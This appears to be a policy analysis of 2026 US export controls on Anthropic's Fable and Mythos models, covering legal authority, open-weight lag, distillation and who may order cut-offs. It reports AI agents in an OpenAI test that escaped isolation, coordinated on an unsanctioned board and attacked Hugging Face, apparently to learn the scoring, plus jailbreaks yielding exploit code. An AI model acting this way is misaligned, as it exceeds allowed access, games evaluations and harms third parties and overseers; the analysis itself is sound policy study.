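Commerce acted under export-control law, which mostly deals with goods and technical secrets that leave the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department its authority. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item.

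If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from India, US export regulations treat this as an export to India, even though the design never leaves the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is how an order about exports could apply to people living in the United States.

BIS normally publishes its controls so companies can look up whether their products need a licence. But it can send an individual company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular item now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation, and violating it can bring civil and criminal penalties. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

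Lutnick's letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes in detail. One is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. Anthropic formally faced a licensing requirement rather than a ban, but it couldn't lawfully serve foreign users until it had a licence.

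It's doubtful whether any of this applies to an API. When a customer sends Fable a question, the answer leaves the server but the weights stay on it. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions since, and Mayer Brown points out that they're still on the bureau's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release of it, because such access doesn't reveal the technology.

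Commerce's best reply may be that a rival could distill Fable by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation, so selling access might eventually give away much of what the weights contain. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, a translated version that is nearly unreadable. Experts can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. Distillation is also slow and imperfect, so it would be odd if it turned every answer into a deemed export.

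The comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States, but it doesn't help with customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. The stronger argument for customers abroad is that Anthropic sends them only the model's answers, not the model itself.

The export might be the models' answers, which do reach the user. Rozenshtein points out that instructions for a cyberattack might count as information needed to use equipment that the regulations already control. By itself, this theory would justify blocking only dangerous answers. To stop foreigners from asking Fable harmless questions too, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't hold back the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about. The Harvard essay also notes that Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and named no equipment that their answers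 might help someone use.

Export law fits the weights much better, since anyone who has them has the model. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but that May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. In any case, a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's employees but almost none of its customers.

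The military-intelligence rule is also an awkward basis for a worldwide order. It concerns particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

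The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt by letting BIS control foreigners' remote use of items already covered by the export regulations. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has. Even if the bill became law, officials would still need to show that the model was a controlled item.

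One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge to vacate the order. Legion is an American legal-software company with employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Commerce lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued. That may have left the judge with nothing to vacate, although Legion could argue that the department might reimpose them. Legion had already lost access to the model before a court could consider whether the order was lawful.

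### How serious was the flaw?

Both sides accept that someone found a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models. Sacks claimed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused because it put keeping its consumer product on sale ahead of safety. Rozenshtein relays this account, in which the administration imposed the export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

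Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which unlocked a specific behaviour rather than a whole class of dangerous ones. It said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this code in its first statement.

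The company then gave other models the same tasks. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are the best public evidence on either side because they compare Fable with named models on the same tasks. But Anthropic ran them itself, and they measure only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. Since the model behind Fable's safeguards is far more capable than Haiku, someone else might have used the same technique to get something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Officials with a few days to decide could reasonably have wanted more proof of that. This would have justified a short suspension with a review date, but Lutnick's letter applied until further notice.

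In its two statements, Anthropic does not address Sacks's claim that it refused to act. The official who spoke to Axios described a different disagreement, in which the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The difference matters because refusing to fix a known flaw would be considerably worse than refusing to delay a launch while the government improved its own defences.

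The government has said little about its analysis. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is describing their view accurately, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. The order looks like an overreaction on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which was harmed by the order.

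Nobody had agreed in advance how bad a jailbreak has to be before a model is taken off the market. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so applying the government's standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily other people could find the technique.

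By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. A regulator could use a scale like this to set a threshold for suspending a model, but shouldn't let the companies do the scoring, since they lose money when a score is high.

### The terms of the return

Before Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic admits that the filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary programmers too.

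Lutnick set out the other terms in a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

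Fable returned to Anthropic's own products and API on 1 July. The company promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible but gave no date.

Restoring the models took far longer than removing them, mainly because the two sides had to review Amazon's report, build the filter and negotiate terms. The procedure also makes it easier for Commerce to impose a licence requirement than for a company to obtain a licence. Kessler told the House committee that BIS can send an "is informed" letter without formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications alongside Commerce.

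Members of Congress also struggled to find out what Commerce had done. Bloomberg obtained and published Commerce's letter on 16 June. Two days later, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, set out House members' understanding of that letter's legal basis, pieced together from public accounts and conversations with experts. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

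### When voluntary review becomes a licence

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a much gentler approach. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The government and developers would also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

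*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the restrictions on Anthropic a stark contradiction of that promise. They certainly contradict its spirit, but legally the clause limits only what that section of the executive order authorises, and Commerce relied on the 2018 Act and its own regulations.

The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mail.ru, relaying a Bloomberg report, puts the number of partners at 20. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the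 administration had cleared the model for broad release.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models can't freely refuse a request. Kessler came close to confirming this at the hearing. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignored the process in Trump's order, and that companies now knew this. According to Mail.ru's summary, Politico also found that companies were reluctant even to ask the White House for clearer rules because they feared attracting export controls themselves.

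However, no law required OpenAI to wait, and it might have agreed to a 12-day delay even if Anthropic had never received a letter. One example can't show whether the letter made a difference. If a developer refused to wait, Commerce would have to use the same doubtful reading of export law again, this time against a company that might go to court.

The arrangement is easiest to call licensing in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic now has to work with the government on releasing future models. Commerce can reportedly restore the controls if the company doesn't. For other developers, the arrangement is closer to a request backed by a threat.

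Some critics suspected that officials were less concerned about safety than about Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in its *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The later request to OpenAI is some evidence against this, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. However, that request led to a delay rather than a shutdown like Anthropic's.

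Published criteria would have made these suspicions easier to test. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some of the tests should stay classified. She points out that export rules have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies can tell whether the rules apply to them. A compute or capability threshold could serve the same purpose for AI models.

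Secrecy may also favour the largest developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies have read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants it published. A start-up that can't read the rules can't design its model or plan its launch around them. As of mid-October, the administration still hadn't released the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

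## What API control does not reach

The unpublished framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight models could easily be added to its text, but someone who has downloaded a model can run it without asking for access, so there would be no key to revoke.

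Open weights are probably the largest gap in API control. Some customers get access under false names or with stolen keys, and when the developer closes the account, they keep what they already obtained. Developers use their own models without a customer account. Some developers work in countries whose governments have no interest in enforcing another country's rules.

### Open-weight models and the time a cut-off buys

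Bans and withdrawals don't affect copies of published weights. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can also bypass its safeguards.

Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI and CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tested Fable's safeguards, both measure general capability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested cyber abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index for cybersecurity alone. Raschka (2026) gives the newest figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which compares release dates on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

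| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

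It's unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range for cyber tasks was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since fallen, but Epoch AI's general estimate has grown slightly from about three months in October 2025. Raschka's lags at release rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models if developers tune for them, in which case the true lag is longer.

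In AISI's tests, how far the open model GLM-5.2 lagged behind closed models depended on the task. On 70 short cyber exercises, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warned that these results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the big jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

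By August there was some evidence that an open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview in cyber capability. In a comparison run by Anthropic, GLM-5.3, released by the Chinese company Z.ai, built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a test using flaws in Google Chrome, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting such models, so its results need independent support. CAISI did rate GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but one close benchmark result doesn't show that it equals Mythos Preview.

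Cutting off access to a closed model can deny people its abilities only until an open-weight model matches them. Suppose that takes four months from the closed model's launch. If a government withdraws the closed model after one month, it denies people those abilities for about three months. If it waits until the fifth month, anyone who can run the open model will still have them, but the withdrawal will still disrupt every business that built on the closed one.

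Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights on 4 November, 145 days after Commerce's June order. By this rough measure, the order could have kept Fable 5's general level of ability from foreign users for at most 145 days, even if Commerce had never lifted it. Banning a customer from all closed frontier models has a more lasting effect because those models keep improving, so the customer stays a few months behind for as long as the ban lasts and open models lag closed ones.

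The delay is longer for people without much computing power, because the largest open models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Someone without a server can rent time from a company that hosts the larger models, but a regulator can order that company to refuse access.

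Defenders can use the delay to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while access to Mythos Preview was limited. But each flaw still has to be fixed on users' computers after it is found. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. The delay stops being useful when attackers get a capable model, even if many users are still waiting for their updates.

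### Fraudulent accounts, resale and stolen keys

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were collecting answers to train their own models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said one network that resold access had controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

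The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. A customer on Anthropic's lowest tier could send that many in about 14 minutes without exceeding the rate limit, so checking accounts one at a time would probably not have revealed a campaign of this size. A developer has to find what the accounts have in common, which is much harder than checking one customer's documents.

Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's count or its attribution to particular companies. The share attributed to DeepSeek is small, and some of it may have been ordinary testing. But the figure of 24,000 is more likely to understate the number of fraudulent accounts than to overstate it, since Anthropic could count only the accounts it found.

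Criminals can also use a real customer's key. In 2024 Microsoft discovered that a group was using keys stolen from its customers to reach OpenAI's image generator through Microsoft's cloud, and was selling that access. Microsoft revoked the access and sued. Identity checks would not have helped, because the account holders were genuine customers.

GitGuardian, which sells leak-detection tools, counted 23.8 million newly exposed passwords, keys and other secrets on public GitHub pages in 2024, most of them unrelated to AI. It also found that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked, so many organisations evidently leave exposed credentials active for years. AI developers can remove much of this risk by issuing short-lived tokens and automatically cancelling leaked credentials. Fraudulent accounts are harder to stop because there is no victim to warn the developer.

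### What a revoked key leaves behind

Revoking a key stops further requests but can't delete an answer that the customer has already saved. If the answer helped someone write an exploit, the software's maker can make it less useful by fixing the flaw. There is no similar fix for instructions that help someone make a weapon, so the AI developer has to block the answer before it leaves the server.

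Revoking API access gives only partial control over the training data that rivals collect from a model. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign to collect this data before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Closing the accounts at that stage can limit how much a rival collects, but the rival keeps the exchanges it already has. Once it trains a model on them, deleting the original text doesn't remove what the model has learned.

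The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later repeated the accusation against Moonshot. If he is right, answers that Anthropic supplied through a controlled API helped train models whose weights anyone can now download. Revoking Moonshot's API access would not affect the downloaded copies.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. This is plausible, because a rival can imitate only the answers it receives, and Anthropic's filters block many answers about exploits. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on security tasks, so the result is only indirect evidence and can't settle the accusation of distillation.

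If rivals depend heavily on distillation, catching fraudulent accounts earlier would give everyone more time before open models catch up. If rivals would have made nearly the same progress without it, better account checks would protect Anthropic's business but barely change when dangerous abilities become public.

### Models used inside the developer

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that agents whose cyber abilities it had been testing had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026).

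METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

No regulator could have prevented this by revoking a customer's key, since no customer was involved. OpenAI ran the computers and could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't know what they were doing. Giving every internal agent its own credentials and logging its connections would make such behaviour easier to trace. But the developer would still be policing itself unless outside inspectors could see the logs. The quarterly summaries of internal risk that New York requires would arrive too late to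 stop an attack lasting three days.

The size of this gap is hard to estimate because developers rarely disclose how they use unreleased models. The gap is probably widest shortly before a release, when the developer has a more capable model than anyone outside. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the French non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use an open model during an attack, and most hospitals don't have such engineers.

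### Developers outside the regime

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that little more than a week after the June order, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was drawing attention for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out over many steps. Foreign programmers who had lost Fable could switch to it for ordinary work.

GLM-5.2 was a much poorer substitute when used for hacking. CAISI judged that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The order may therefore have denied foreign attackers something useful while it lasted, even though most other customers had an alternative.

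Foreign developers that host their own models can cut off users just as Anthropic can, but only their own governments can reliably make them do so. The US government has little direct power over Z.ai's servers. China could restrict what its laboratories send abroad, and has proposed export controls on large models. Publishing weights and operating abroad are separate problems, but they currently overlap heavily. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is about three months behind its Chinese counterpart, according to Raschka's figures.

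Most countries have no frontier developer to give orders to. Ansari observes that a request may come from one country, go to a provider based in a second and run in a data centre in a third. He argues that controlling how people use models is the only effective power governments have in much of the world. Such a government would mostly have to rely on delisting to act against a foreign developer.

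### Ansari's ratings of who API control can stop

Ansari's study of twenty mechanisms is useful here because it rates each of them against different kinds of offender. Six of the mechanisms monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that such records are true, and seven restrict use. He first rated how ready each one was on a four-point scale:

- a major provider already has the technical basis in production;
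- the technology exists but needs two or three years of further work;
- important parts are missing and may take five to ten years;
- the mechanism exists only as an idea.

Ansari took the scale from his earlier study of computer chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Where sources disagreed, he chose the less ready rating. He put fifteen mechanisms on the first step, two on the second, two on the third and one on the fourth.

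The second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random, and rated two of them one step more strictly than Ansari did. Ansari measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.74 in the version he had planned to use, which penalises small disagreements lightly, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, neither number is precise. Using the second rater's ratings for the two disputed mechanisms would lower the headline count from fifteen to thirteen.

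Ansari then judged each mechanism against offenders with three levels of resources and in four roles: developer, deployer (whoever operates the system that serves the model), user, and someone who retrains the model. The numbers below show how many of the twenty mechanisms he considered adequate for two of the roles.

| Offender's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
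| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

The zero follows almost by definition, because a state that runs a model on its own servers bypasses the commercial platforms' records, filters and bans. Three mechanisms still got a partial rating. Two use cryptography, one to prove which model is running and the other to sign a record of its actions. The third, rate limits, got a partial rating because Ansari assumes that even a state would have to go through commercial platforms to operate at commercial scale.

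His ratings for developers are consistent with the problem of internal use. Of the 60 ratings in that column, 45 are "not applicable", because these mechanisms apply when a model is serving requests, and a developer can do harm before then.

The second rater checked only how ready the mechanisms were, so the ratings against offenders are one researcher's judgement. That researcher also relied on the providers' documentation and didn't test their systems by attacking them. The overall pattern is convincing because it follows from who controls the server. The exact numbers are less reliable, and the 13 doesn't mean that API control stops 65% of ordinary offenders.

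For models that people run on their own machines, Ansari relies on controlling the chips instead. But his hardware study cites an estimate that a chip able to meter its own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. At the current lag, several generations of open-weight models would appear in that time.

### Whether delay stops ordinary offenders

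The best reply to all this is that most offenders aren't states. A typical fraudster may not be able to set up a trillion-parameter model, and may give up if a developer closes two accounts in a row. Access controls, like locks, are useful even though some people get past them. Ansari's ratings against users with few resources support this, as does the trade in stolen access, because nobody would pay for it if legitimate access or an open model served them equally well.

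However, an offender who switches to an open model may not pay more. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The offender does lose some ability and has to find another host or learn to run the model. The loss of ability was considerable when open models were far behind on cyber tasks, but it is smaller now and may be close to nothing for spam or simple fraud.

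Developers could test how much bans delay users by tracking what happens after each ban. They already try to recognise returning customers, so they could publish how many banned users come back within a month and how long their fraudulent accounts last. If most return within a day, bans cause little delay. A banned user who doesn't return may have moved to a competitor or an open model, so several providers would need to compare their records to judge whether bans work.

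GLM-5.3's release also offers a natural experiment on whether restrictions on closed models had been holding criminals back. If they had, investigators should find more attacks using open models after August 2026, and the black-market price of stolen access to closed models should fall. If neither happens, either the restrictions weren't holding many people back or GLM-5.3 is a worse substitute than Anthropic's tests suggest. Interviews with people convicted of such attacks could help show which explanation is right.

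To show what defenders did with the delay, the Glasswing partners could also report how many of their 10,000 vulnerabilities had been fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, by the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

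## Who may order a cut-off, and the legal limits

Cutting off a closed model may keep its abilities from people for only a few months, so whoever orders a cut-off must be able to act within days. But officials and companies make more mistakes when they hurry, and one mistaken order can take a product away from millions of people. Proposals differ on who should have this power, and US law limits each candidate in a different way.

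### Candidates for the power

Developers can already cut off customers under their contracts, which often let them end the service even if the customer has broken no rule. They can reasonably say that the public will blame them for any harm. The US Constitution restricts governments, not companies, so a customer who loses access can usually sue only for breach of contract, which is little help if the contract allowed the cut-off. Competition law generally lets a single company choose its customers unless it is protecting a monopoly. That is why Anthropic could drop Windsurf for commercial reasons.

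Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. He thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A developer could choose to have one of them certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models couldn't sue the developer for damages under tort law. The certificate would cover the whole company rather than each model, because developers update their models almost weekly.

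Such a body could threaten to withdraw the certificate, which would expose the developer to lawsuits but leave its API running. The threat would not affect a developer that never opted in. Ball's scheme gives developers a good reason to behave well over several years, but it's a poor way to take a dangerous model offline quickly.

A public agency could order a cut-off if it had the right powers. McKernon and colleagues' registry would let officials act when a model's entry is missing or false, but not when the entry is accurate and the model is dangerous. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, would fill this gap. Senior officials in named offices could temporarily halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a model already in service. The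 blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

An emergency order under ARI's blueprint would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered it, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a set period, which the blueprint doesn't specify. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

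ARI would also use private verifiers once enough good ones exist, but only the government could impose binding penalties. Two verifiers would examine each area of risk, and the government would eventually assign one of them to stop developers from choosing only lenient ones. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model after a third party has assessed it. The government would then have evidence before it issued an order, which makes sense for a model awaiting release. Getting that evidence first would be harder when someone finds a flaw three days after launch, unless the assessors already know the model well.

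In the securities industry, a private body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can fine or expel American brokerage firms, most of which must belong to it to deal with the public. There have been reports of a plan for a similar AI body, but Congress hasn't passed a law requiring AI developers to join one. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with similar power would probably need a government official to review an expulsion before it took effect.

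It seems best to let developers deal with their own customers and private assessors test models, but only a public official should be able to order a model off the market for everyone. A judge should have to confirm that order soon afterwards.

### What authority a US agency needs

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no existing agency has clear authority to restrict API access to frontier models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's decision on a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity generation away from coal. In 2024, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

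The Defense Production Act lets the president direct supplies to national defence. Mark and Scher consider it too risky a legal basis because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to keep products from people. They wrote nine months before the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, but their objection applies there too. If Congress didn't clearly treat an API request as an export, a court may doubt that it meant to let Commerce take a major model offline.

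It can be hard to get that argument before a judge, though, because the 2018 export-control Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary provisions on judicial review. A company can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but it can't make the usual complaint that a decision was arbitrary. A new law on AI cut-offs should allow that complaint too.

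Even with clear authority, an agency might be too slow if it had to write a new rule for each danger. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a significant proposed rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps could total 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. On most estimates, an open-weight model would have caught up by then.

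Collecting information from developers can take just as long, because the budget office must approve standard questions put to ten or more people. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 with the office's 60-day review. Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, and a 2012 survey by Congress's auditors found that agencies issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. But courts interpret the exception narrowly. Congress would do better to set the general standard in law and let the agency apply it through individual orders.

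### Whether restricting an API restricts speech

People use language models to write, so a government that blocks access to one may be restricting their speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, although the model has no right to free speech. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on this and could decide that the First Amendment doesn't apply.

If the First Amendment applies, a rule requiring permission to use a model is a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone speaks. Courts presume that a direct ban on publishing is unconstitutional. Under the test usually quoted from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, such a ban is allowed only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

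Mark and Scher think that restricting API access would be an administrative prior restraint, which courts judge less harshly. It would resemble a permit system, and courts accept those if they have four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A rule that ignores what people say, such as a permit requirement for large events in a park, doesn't need all of these.

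The June order would probably have failed this test. Commerce published no standard for when a model becomes too dangerous to sell, and it didn't have to justify the order to a judge.

Some of these safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Supreme Court said that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court, and can hold it back in the meantime only for a short, fixed period that preserves the status quo. In a 1971 case about obscene photographs seized by customs officers, the Court allowed the government 14 days to start proceedings and 60 more to finish them. Withdrawing a model that people already use, unlike refusing to license an unreleased one, would change the status quo, so it is especially important for a judge to review a withdrawal quickly.

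A judge would examine the restriction more strictly if it targets particular content. A requirement to block instructions for biological weapons targets content, so the government would have to show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. A rule that applies regardless of content only has to serve an important interest in a reasonable way.

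This could give officials an incentive to issue broader orders. An order that blocks only dangerous biology answers may face the harder test, while an order that shuts down the whole model may face the easier one, even though it silences far more harmless speech. A statute can reduce this problem by requiring officials to choose the narrowest order that would work.

### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution also requires due process, meaning a fair procedure when the government takes away someone's property or liberty. Mark and Scher think a system that approves models before release could meet this requirement with little difficulty, provided the law says what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A withdrawal is harder to defend because the developer has already sold access to the model and customers have built on it.

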